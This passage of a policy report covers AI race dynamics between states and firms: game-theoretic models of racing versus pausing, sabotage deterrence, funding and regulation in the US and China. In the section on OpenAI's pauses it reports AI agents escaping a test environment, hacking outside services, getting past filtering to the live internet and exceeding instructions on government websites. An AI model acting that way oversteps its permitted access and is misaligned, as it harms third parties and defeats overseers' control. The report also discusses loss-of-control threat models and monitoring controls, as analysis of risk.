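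Because the model lets states choose only between racing and pausing, it also leaves out the incentive to cut corners slightly. Roussel and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that governments make coarse decisions, and suggest adding a middle option in later work. Among equal states with C at 2, racing at a 15% risk against a pausing rival has a payoff of 0.45, less than the 0.50 from pausing. But a state that could cut corners slightly, accepting a 5% risk, would get 0.53. Full mutual caution is stable against such small violations only if C is at least 4. An agreement would therefore need inspectors who could detect modest lapses in safety as well as an open race to superintelligence.

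### Whether states fear losing control more than they did

Decisions depend on what governments believe the cost C to be, and the paper argues that this perceived cost is rising. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and hundreds of researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

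This is weak evidence of a trend in what states believe. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and each poll measures opinion at only one point in time. The polls also measure how worried people are, which depends on both the probability of a catastrophe and its severity, while the model fixes the probability at 15% and varies only the severity. Governments sacrifice little by making declarations and founding institutes compared with giving up a lead, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, whose proposal the paper supports. The paper concedes that competition still dominates, and that leaders facing elections may neglect their country's long-term interest.

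### Why winning may not pay

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant its two premises: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. In their view, if both premises are true, the race is likely to end in disaster for the winner.

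The race could start a war before it produces a winner. A nuclear power that expects another country's AI to neutralise its deterrent has a reason to attack that country's data centres first. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this and find problems with each. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no need to race against it. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but the project would be too big to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win the race, but it would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety. The rival could also erase the lead by stealing the technology, and security good enough to prevent that would give it more reason to attack.

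A state that got through this could still lose control of its AI. An AI that can defeat a great power's armed forces can also destroy the country that built it. For a state to gain a decisive lead, its AI's abilities would have to grow too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give enormous power to a few people, such as the heads of one company or security agency. They could use that power to seize control of their own country, so the United States might lose the democracy it meant to protect even if it won the race.

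Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning but would race if it expected its rival to. They also show how restraint can fail. Suppose the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China builds one. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. By the same arithmetic, imperfect inspections would be enough if they reduced the American estimate of China's chances to below 10%.

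Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most, since a project to build it would need huge, visible data centres and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That separation is doubtful, because companies now pursue superintelligence by improving the general-purpose systems they sell, so there is no separate project for an inspector to find. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if training were spread across many sites or used more efficient methods.

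The paper's third danger may also matter less to governments than to citizens, because the people who decide whether to race could be the ones who end up with the power, and some of them might count that as a benefit. The argument about war depends on a decisive advantage, which may be impossible. If it is, the strongest reason to race also disappears, but states could still compete for gradual military and economic gains, and the paper's argument doesn't show that they should stop.

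### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary restraint would work. Armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, they argue, and without verification each side would assume that the other was cheating. They expect states to hold back instead for fear of sabotage, because rivals would disable a project before it was finished if it threatened to give one state dominance or to escape that state's control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

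A rival could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government could not prevent all this. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. In a reversal of the unilateralist's curse, the most worried rival decides whether there is an attack, because any one rival can act alone.

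The threat's effect on the risk threshold depends on how much the developer loses if its project is wrecked, and on whether its rival faces the same threat. Take the developer from the first section, who gains 10 from success, loses 90 in a catastrophe and loses 20 if a rival takes the lead, and suppose that a rival has an even chance of wrecking its project. If a wrecked project leaves the developer no worse off than holding back would have, with a loss of 20, the threshold stays at 30%. If the wasted investment and the damage raise that loss to 30, the threshold falls to 20%. The effect is much greater if the threat also stops the rival from taking the lead, because a developer that knows this loses nothing by holding back. If it would then lose 10 from a wrecked project, it would not advance at any level of risk.

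State backing probably makes sabotage more likely, since a government project looks more like a bid for dominance than a company's chatbot does. But a private firm might draw suspicion too. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage, which protects its developers and might embolden them.

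For deterrence to work, each state has to know how close its rival is to a dangerous system. Even the people running a project find this hard to judge, and a rival has to judge it from outside. The proposal also has conflicting aims on secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so a failure caused by sabotage could look like bad luck. But they also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and a developer that blames bad luck has not learned to fear its rival. An open attack makes the threat clearer but is more likely to start a war.

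Katzke and Futerman describe nearly the same attacks and count them among the dangers of racing. The two papers differ over whether states would see the threat in time and back down. Some analysts cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* consider preventive conflict over AI unlikely, and others doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Rivals who agree with these analysts have little reason to attack, so a racing state has little to fear from them. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and expect the risk of sabotage to push states towards verification. They suggest making the standoff safer by, for example, putting data centres far from cities and using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies.

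### Companies with no government above them

Two models of competing firms show how much of the problem exists without national rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three AI companies in the final stage of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Racing at full speed, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the same research effort, chosen to maximise their combined value, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 5.8%. In a lower-risk case, the two probabilities are 25% and 3.8%.

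The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing firms would put half their computing power into capability research. The model adds the effect of the rule and an explanation of the gap. Under the rule, firms accept another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25%, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A racing firm counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so its threshold is three times as high, or 0.75%. The fear of losing the market to a rival adds 7.5 percentage points, bringing the threshold to 8.25%, so the firm refuses delays that would make everyone much safer.

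Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge accumulates with time. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety knowledge did not grow during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and firms would not slow down either while racing or under a common rule. The best rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, close to a halt. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would leave the risk at 47%.

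Restraint by one firm lowers the risk far less. If one firm alone adopts the common pace, its rivals reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

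Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about voluntary restraint, mainly because the firms in their model can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each firm chooses its research effort once and keeps to it, so a firm that breaks a pledge faces no retaliation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will too. A firm with a small lead may even wait for its rival to catch up, after which they advance together no faster than safety knowledge allows.

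In the earlier illustration of this model, pacing became possible at a disaster risk of 5% a year. If the 10% annual gain from racing together is a 30% gain from a firm's own progress minus a 20% loss from its rival's, pacing becomes the only stable outcome once the risk exceeds 15% a year. Gan's baseline risk is about 90% a year if spread evenly. At that risk, Fudenberg and Koh's firms would race only if a year of their own progress multiplied profits more than sixfold, which is conceivable for AI that surpasses every human expert.

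Gan leaves out foreign competitors, which would weaken the common rule. A government can impose such a rule on its own companies, but it then faces the same problem abroad. A rough estimate comes from treating two countries as the two firms in another of Gan's cases, assuming each country controls its whole industry and values the lead as a company would. The risk is then 53%, lower than 75% but far above 5.8%. Government support could also increase the reward for being early. If a head start mattered twice as much to the contest, the risk in the three-firm case would rise to 81%; if it mattered half as much, the risk would fall to 49%.

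In Fudenberg and Koh's model, concern for rank favours restraint, while a greater appetite for capability in general favours racing. A government that minded its rival's progress more than a firm does, so that the 20% became 25%, would find pacing stable from a risk of 2.5% a year, because racing together would gain it less. If a government cared twice as much as a firm about both its own progress and its rival's, both cutoffs would double, and it would need a risk of 10% before it could sustain pacing. The model has no final victory, so it omits the case of a government that expects the leader to gain permanent dominance. Such a government would have less to fear from retaliation after it broke an agreement.

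National rivalry also undermines pacing by making progress easier to hide. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, report on unreleased systems. Two American companies might agree to this, but the American and Chinese governments would find it much harder to let a foreign evaluator into their most valuable laboratories.

### Making restraint believable

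*Demonstrating Restraint* considers what the United States could do if it gained far more powerful AI than its rivals and wanted to convince them that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise concerns how AI is used, so the United States could make it without slowing development. If rivals believed it, they would fear coming second less. In the Roussel model, that would lower the winner's advantage, W, so a less severe catastrophe would be enough to make a pause attractive.

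The promise is hard to believe because the country making it would later be strong enough to break it. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a state with overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims might change. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help much, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend the same amount and wait. Public promises are somewhat more believable because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and a dominant state might not care what other countries thought.

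Penalties that a state suffers only if it breaks its word are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. To avoid losing them, the United States would have to recover the chips at the same time as it struck the rival. The paper treats this as speculative and politically very unlikely today. For the near term, it suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action.

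The strongest assurance would be to make such an attack impossible, for instance by building AI systems that reliably refused to help with one. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that refusal. Rivals would also have to verify it for every system they knew about and check that there were no secret ones.

Much weaker measures might be enough in practice. A rival that doubts whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or whether the United States would abuse one, needs only enough reassurance to make preventive war look like the worse choice. If it expects to catch up in a few years, the promise has to hold only until then.

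## What the United States gives its AI developers and demands of them

In the models, a developer's gain from advancing is an input. Public records show part of what determines this gain for American companies, namely what the government pays them, what it permits and what it can take away. The payments are the smallest of the three.

### Public money and private money

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department made awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to prototype AI systems for military and administrative work. It committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's award in June.

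The four awards would total $800 million if the department spent every dollar. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, or $800 million every 17 hours, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The comparison is loose, since Google is the only one of these companies that received an award, and some of the $410 billion went to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

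In November 2026 *Fortune* reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The Pentagon's $200 million award therefore equalled about 13 days of Anthropic's revenue when it was new, and little more than one day's revenue a year later.

Sums of this size hardly affect the risk threshold. If public money raised the gain from success by 1% for the developer in the first section's example, its threshold would rise from 30% to 30.07%.

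Developers also don't need the government to finance risks that private investors refuse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

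The tax code probably contributes more than the Pentagon does. A July 2025 law lets companies in any industry deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, instead of over several years. Paying the tax later is worth perhaps 2% to 3% of the equipment's price. If half of the $410 billion went on qualifying equipment, the benefit would be around $5 billion, which is about six times the four ceilings combined but only about 1% of what the companies spent.

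An award may be worth more than its cash if it leads to larger contracts or helps convince other customers that the product can be trusted, but how much more is hard to estimate. All four companies were training frontier models before the Pentagon paid them anything, so the awards do not explain why they started, and nobody can observe what they would have built without them.

### Energy, sites and chips

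On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan and three executive orders. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, explains that one order speeds up the development of data centres and another promotes exports of complete American AI systems. The third places a demand on developers by requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. This condition concerns a model's output and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

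The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes faster environmental reviews, a stronger electricity grid, and federal land for data centres and the power plants that supply them. It also proposes removing conditions unrelated to chipmaking from the subsidies for chip factories. The data-centre order covers, among others, projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand to the grid, and directs the Commerce Department to offer them support such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

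Private investors can't supply permits or federal land. For a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, opening a data centre six months earlier could easily be worth more than $200 million. Help with permits and land could therefore change a developer's payoff in a way that the awards do not.

However, the order helps anyone who builds a large enough data centre in the United States. It may widen the American lead over China, but it leaves the race between American companies about as close as before. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a wider lead can take more precautions. If OpenAI's managers see Anthropic as the rival to beat, a wider national lead doesn't give them more room for precautions, and cheaper construction lets both companies go faster.

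### Shares for the government

The largest sums under discussion would go from the companies to the state. On 4 June 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies, and President Trump confirmed it the next day. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the White House had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund whose returns could pay a dividend to American households. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics.

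In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and any deal might need an act of Congress. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's idea as a 5% contribution from every leading AI company.

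The other companies had not necessarily agreed to this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a Reuters source as saying that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake. The talk of equity surprised some companies, according to the Washington Examiner headline *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

Reports of the talks stop after early July. No agreement or transfer of shares had become public by early December 2026, so the 5% stake remains a proposal. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September, the stake would be worth $70 billion, more than when it was proposed.

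| Item | Amount | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings of the four Pentagon awards, 2025 | $0.8 billion | Developers |
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | Government |
| Private funding OpenAI sought in September 2026 | at least $30 billion | OpenAI |
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2025 | about $410 billion | Suppliers and builders |

A donated stake takes 5% of the gains from the existing owners and gives the developer no money. By contrast, under deals made in May 2026, the Commerce Department is to give nine quantum-computing companies, including IBM, $2.013 billion in grants in return for shares. Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the benefits of AI. It might also win political goodwill, and 5% is much less than the 50% Sanders wanted. The reports establish what OpenAI offered but not which of these reasons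 mattered most.

A stake could also change the government's interest in how fast AI advances, though the fiscal effect would be modest. Washington already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so taking a further 5% of what is left would raise its share of a profitable company's earnings to about 25%. The political effect might be larger, because if households received a yearly cheque from the AI companies, a president who slowed those companies down would reduce those payments.

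The government can also demand control over a company's decisions, as well as money. In return for approving U.S. Steel's merger with Nippon Steel, it obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto the closure of production facilities and certain other decisions. Deutscher notes that nobody knows whether officials would want something similar from AI companies. Such a share could matter more than any dividend, because a veto over shutdowns might extend to a decision to stop training.

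### When the government takes things away

The government has been harshest on Anthropic, one of the four companies with a Pentagon award. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work.

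In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

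The designation reduces what Anthropic can earn from a better model, because it cuts off some customers. But Anthropic was designated for limiting what others could do with its product, not for improving its models, so a competitor watching the case would learn that setting such limits loses customers. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, but a developer needs some such ability to correct or withdraw a model that misbehaves.

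In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns that they lacked proper safeguards. The controls reportedly suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. The department had lifted the controls by 1 July, so they lasted a month at most. If they had stayed in place, they would have made it harder to sell a powerful model without adequate safeguards, which would have given the developer a commercial reason to finish the safeguards first.

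Both measures hit the same company, so it is unclear what other developers should learn from them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, and Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman". A rival could conclude from the export controls that it should invest in safeguards, or that it should stay on good terms with the White House, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

The threat of losing permission can move the threshold more than the Pentagon's money does. If the example developer expected a ban to halve its gain from success, its threshold would fall from 30% to about 26%. The fall is limited because the developer would still fear a rival taking the lead, a fear worth 20 in the example. If a ban would also give a competitor the lead, the developer might be keener to get ahead before officials could act.

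The designation has not visibly damaged Anthropic's business so far. The company's revenue in the quarter when both courts ruled was twelve times that of a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster without the designation, but Anthropic did not need the Pentagon as a customer to keep developing AI.

Some demands are not punitive. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells the government to work "collaboratively" with companies to harden computer systems and protect American technology from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Officials have since examined new models more closely, though companies choose whether to submit them for review. Fortune (2026) reported that week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which suggests they didn't expect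 it to burden them much.

### The White House Accord

The government's main safety demand is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who uses that term for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks for:

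- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. It leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

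It also had no dates at first, but the government's AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the companies in early December. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, then release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

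The accord may still affect what a company gains by advancing. A bad audit would be awkward for a company that wants to sell shares to the public, and a board that has received a written warning can't later plead ignorance in court. Both effects depend on the findings becoming known outside the company. The accord requires companies to hire an auditor but, as Gan observed, doesn't limit the pace of development, so it doesn't reduce their fear of being overtaken.

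### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work. This conflicts with a pure race model, in which a developer cares only about finishing first and so will not stop while its rivals are free to continue.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold, according to Fortune (2026). It had also delayed parts of its work on Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of concerns about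 hacking.

The second pause followed an incident during training on 20 September. An AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI first stopped that run, then decided to halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. It lifted the pause on 1 October, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). That was 11 days after the incident, but the wider halt was probably shorter, since the press first reported it on 26 September. Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access.

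If the pure race model means that a racing company never stops, it is wrong about OpenAI, which paused even though no agreement obliged its competitors to do the same and the president was not asking it to stop. In the week of the second pause, Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about the dangers of AI, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

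A slightly less idealized model can easily account for the two pauses, because they were short. Together they lasted at most 25 days, less than 5% of the 18 months that Gan's racing firms need to finish, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI has since released Astra, and a later version is among the strongest public models, so the company did not visibly lose its place near the front because of the delays.

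Stopping also had commercial advantages. A model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation. An agent that can ask a chatbot for the answers may not be learning to search, so the flawed run might have been of little use anyway. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents went beyond their instructions while gathering data from the websites of federal agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had warned those agencies. A company that sells to the government has an interest in being seen to respond to such problems.

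Suppose a company sincerely worried about catastrophe would pause after such an incident 95% of the time, and a company that cared only about winning would pause 70% of the time. After seeing a pause, someone who had thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the company is sincerely worried at 58%. The percentages are invented, but any plausible pair gives a similar result, because both kinds of company have good reasons to stop for a week or two.

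A long pause would distinguish the two much better, since a company that cared only about winning would not pause for six months while a competitor overtook it. The hold on the largest reinforcement-learning runs comes closest to such a test, but OpenAI has not said how much it delayed the company's work. Other evidence about OpenAI's motives conflicts. Altman said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

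OpenAI held a Pentagon award and was offering the government a stake in itself when it paused, and there is no public sign that officials objected. OpenAI's president signed the accord on 29 September, while the second pause was still in force. Backing this loose evidently leaves a company free to stop for two weeks. No American company has yet tested whether Washington would be as relaxed about a year-long halt while Chinese developers were catching up.

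## What China and other states give their AI developers

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, so a year-long American halt would probably last longer than the American lead. How much that matters depends on what the Chinese government wants from AI and how firmly it can steer the companies that build it.

### The size of the American lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and withheld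 two of them from developers so that models could not train on the answers. In November the writer Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

By other measures, the American lead looks much smaller. When the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" that lead. The model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible part of websites on Arena, a site that ranks models. But in the same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was significantly below the frontier at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 also fell from third in the world for general ability in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the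 world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3%. Such percentages are hard to interpret. On a rating scale where the best models score around 1,500, such as Arena's, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Two models with ratings that close can still be half a year apart on hard problems.

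A gap measured in months is easier to understand, but its size depends on the method. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst has to compare it with the nearest American model above or below it, or fit a smooth line through all the American models. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are mostly Chinese, trailing closed models by 8 points on the index, or four months. Dividing those 8 points by the index's long-run growth of about 14 points a year gives a gap of seven months instead. All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released.

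OpenAI's two brief pauses used up only a small part of the lead, by any of the estimates in months. A longer halt would let Chinese developers reach the point where the Americans stopped, but they might then slow down. Some of them train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, so a pause would take away part of what they learn from. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a congressional committee, says that distillation helps only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories also make real advances of their own.

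A country a few months behind could be like the dangerous laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, but only if it wants the same prize as the leader and is hostile enough to take risks to win it.

### DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is China's best-known AI developer, and until 2026 it had no outside investors. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. So DeepSeek had no state shareholder when it built the models that made it famous in early 2025, much as the American companies trained frontier models before the Pentagon paid them.

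It has since raised money twice:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) |
| Value of the company afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, about 20 billion | Tencent and funds backed by CATL, about 10 billion each |
| Known state-linked investors | National AI Industry Investment Fund, 1 billion | China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity, about 8 billion each; China Telecom, less |
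| Who can vote | Liang and the national fund | not disclosed |

Liang designed the June round to keep control. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages instead of directly in DeepSeek. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time. These terms come from a single report by The Information, a technology news outlet, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

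The state therefore got votes in DeepSeek, though very few, while Tencent, one of China's largest companies, got none. The state fund's contribution, which TrendForce (2026) put at 1 billion yuan, would buy about 0.25% of DeepSeek. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, notes earlier speculation that a much bigger state fund, which finances the chip industry, would lead the round.

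A tiny stake can bring influence if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a government-linked firm bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Nobody has reported a similar arrangement at DeepSeek.

State-linked investors put in far more money in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes them as among China's "most powerful state-backed institutions". Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the contributors from company registration records. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, paid about $1.2 billion, six times the ceiling of a Pentagon award. But the contributions from China Mobile and the Citic entity, together with the national fund's June investment, bought just under 3% of DeepSeek, less than the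 5% OpenAI suggested giving to the US government.

DeepSeek could probably have found the money elsewhere. It first sought 50 billion yuan and doubled the target because so many investors wanted to take part. Without China Mobile, China Telecom and the Citic entity, the round would still have raised more than 80 billion yuan. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that computing power is the main priority for the new funds and DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. The investment lets DeepSeek train larger models, but most of that effect would have happened without the state.

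### Control without shares

Beijing has stronger ways to influence DeepSeek than voting 0.25% of its shares. It controls which chips the company can buy. After Washington relaxed its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted their import to help Chinese chipmakers, as Kyle Chan reports in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Beijing also controls access to the market, because companies have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator since 2023. The regulator mostly checks their political content but could refuse a model for any reason.

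The government can also punish founders. In 2020 it subjected Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, to what Wang calls a "regulatory storm", and Wang thinks the heads of Chinese AI laboratories cannot forget it. State shareholders may protect them, since officials have less reason to ruin a company that state firms partly own.

These powers can speed a developer up or slow it down. A president who wanted to halt American AI development would face lawsuits and Congress. China's leaders could do it by withholding chips and electricity, and a company would find it very hard to resist. That should make it easier for China to keep an agreement on AI if it wanted one. But it would not make cheating easier to detect, since the same officials could order a company to continue in secret.

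### Public funds, cheap computing and AI Plus

DeepSeek's late and limited use of state money is unusual in Chinese technology. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes layers of national funds, city and provincial funds, state-owned companies and privately managed funds that invest public money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, partly because foreign and private investors retreated. The figure covers every industry and omits what technology companies spend themselves, so it does not mean that the state pays for 90% of Chinese AI.

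China's spending is modest by American standards. A new national venture capital fund is to reach $138 billion, with robots and other "embodied AI" among its main targets. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned this spring to spend $650 billion in 2026, which equals the whole Chinese fund every eleven weeks. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years. Officials have told state funds to accept long waits for a return, and how much risk the funds encourage depends partly on who absorbs their losses.

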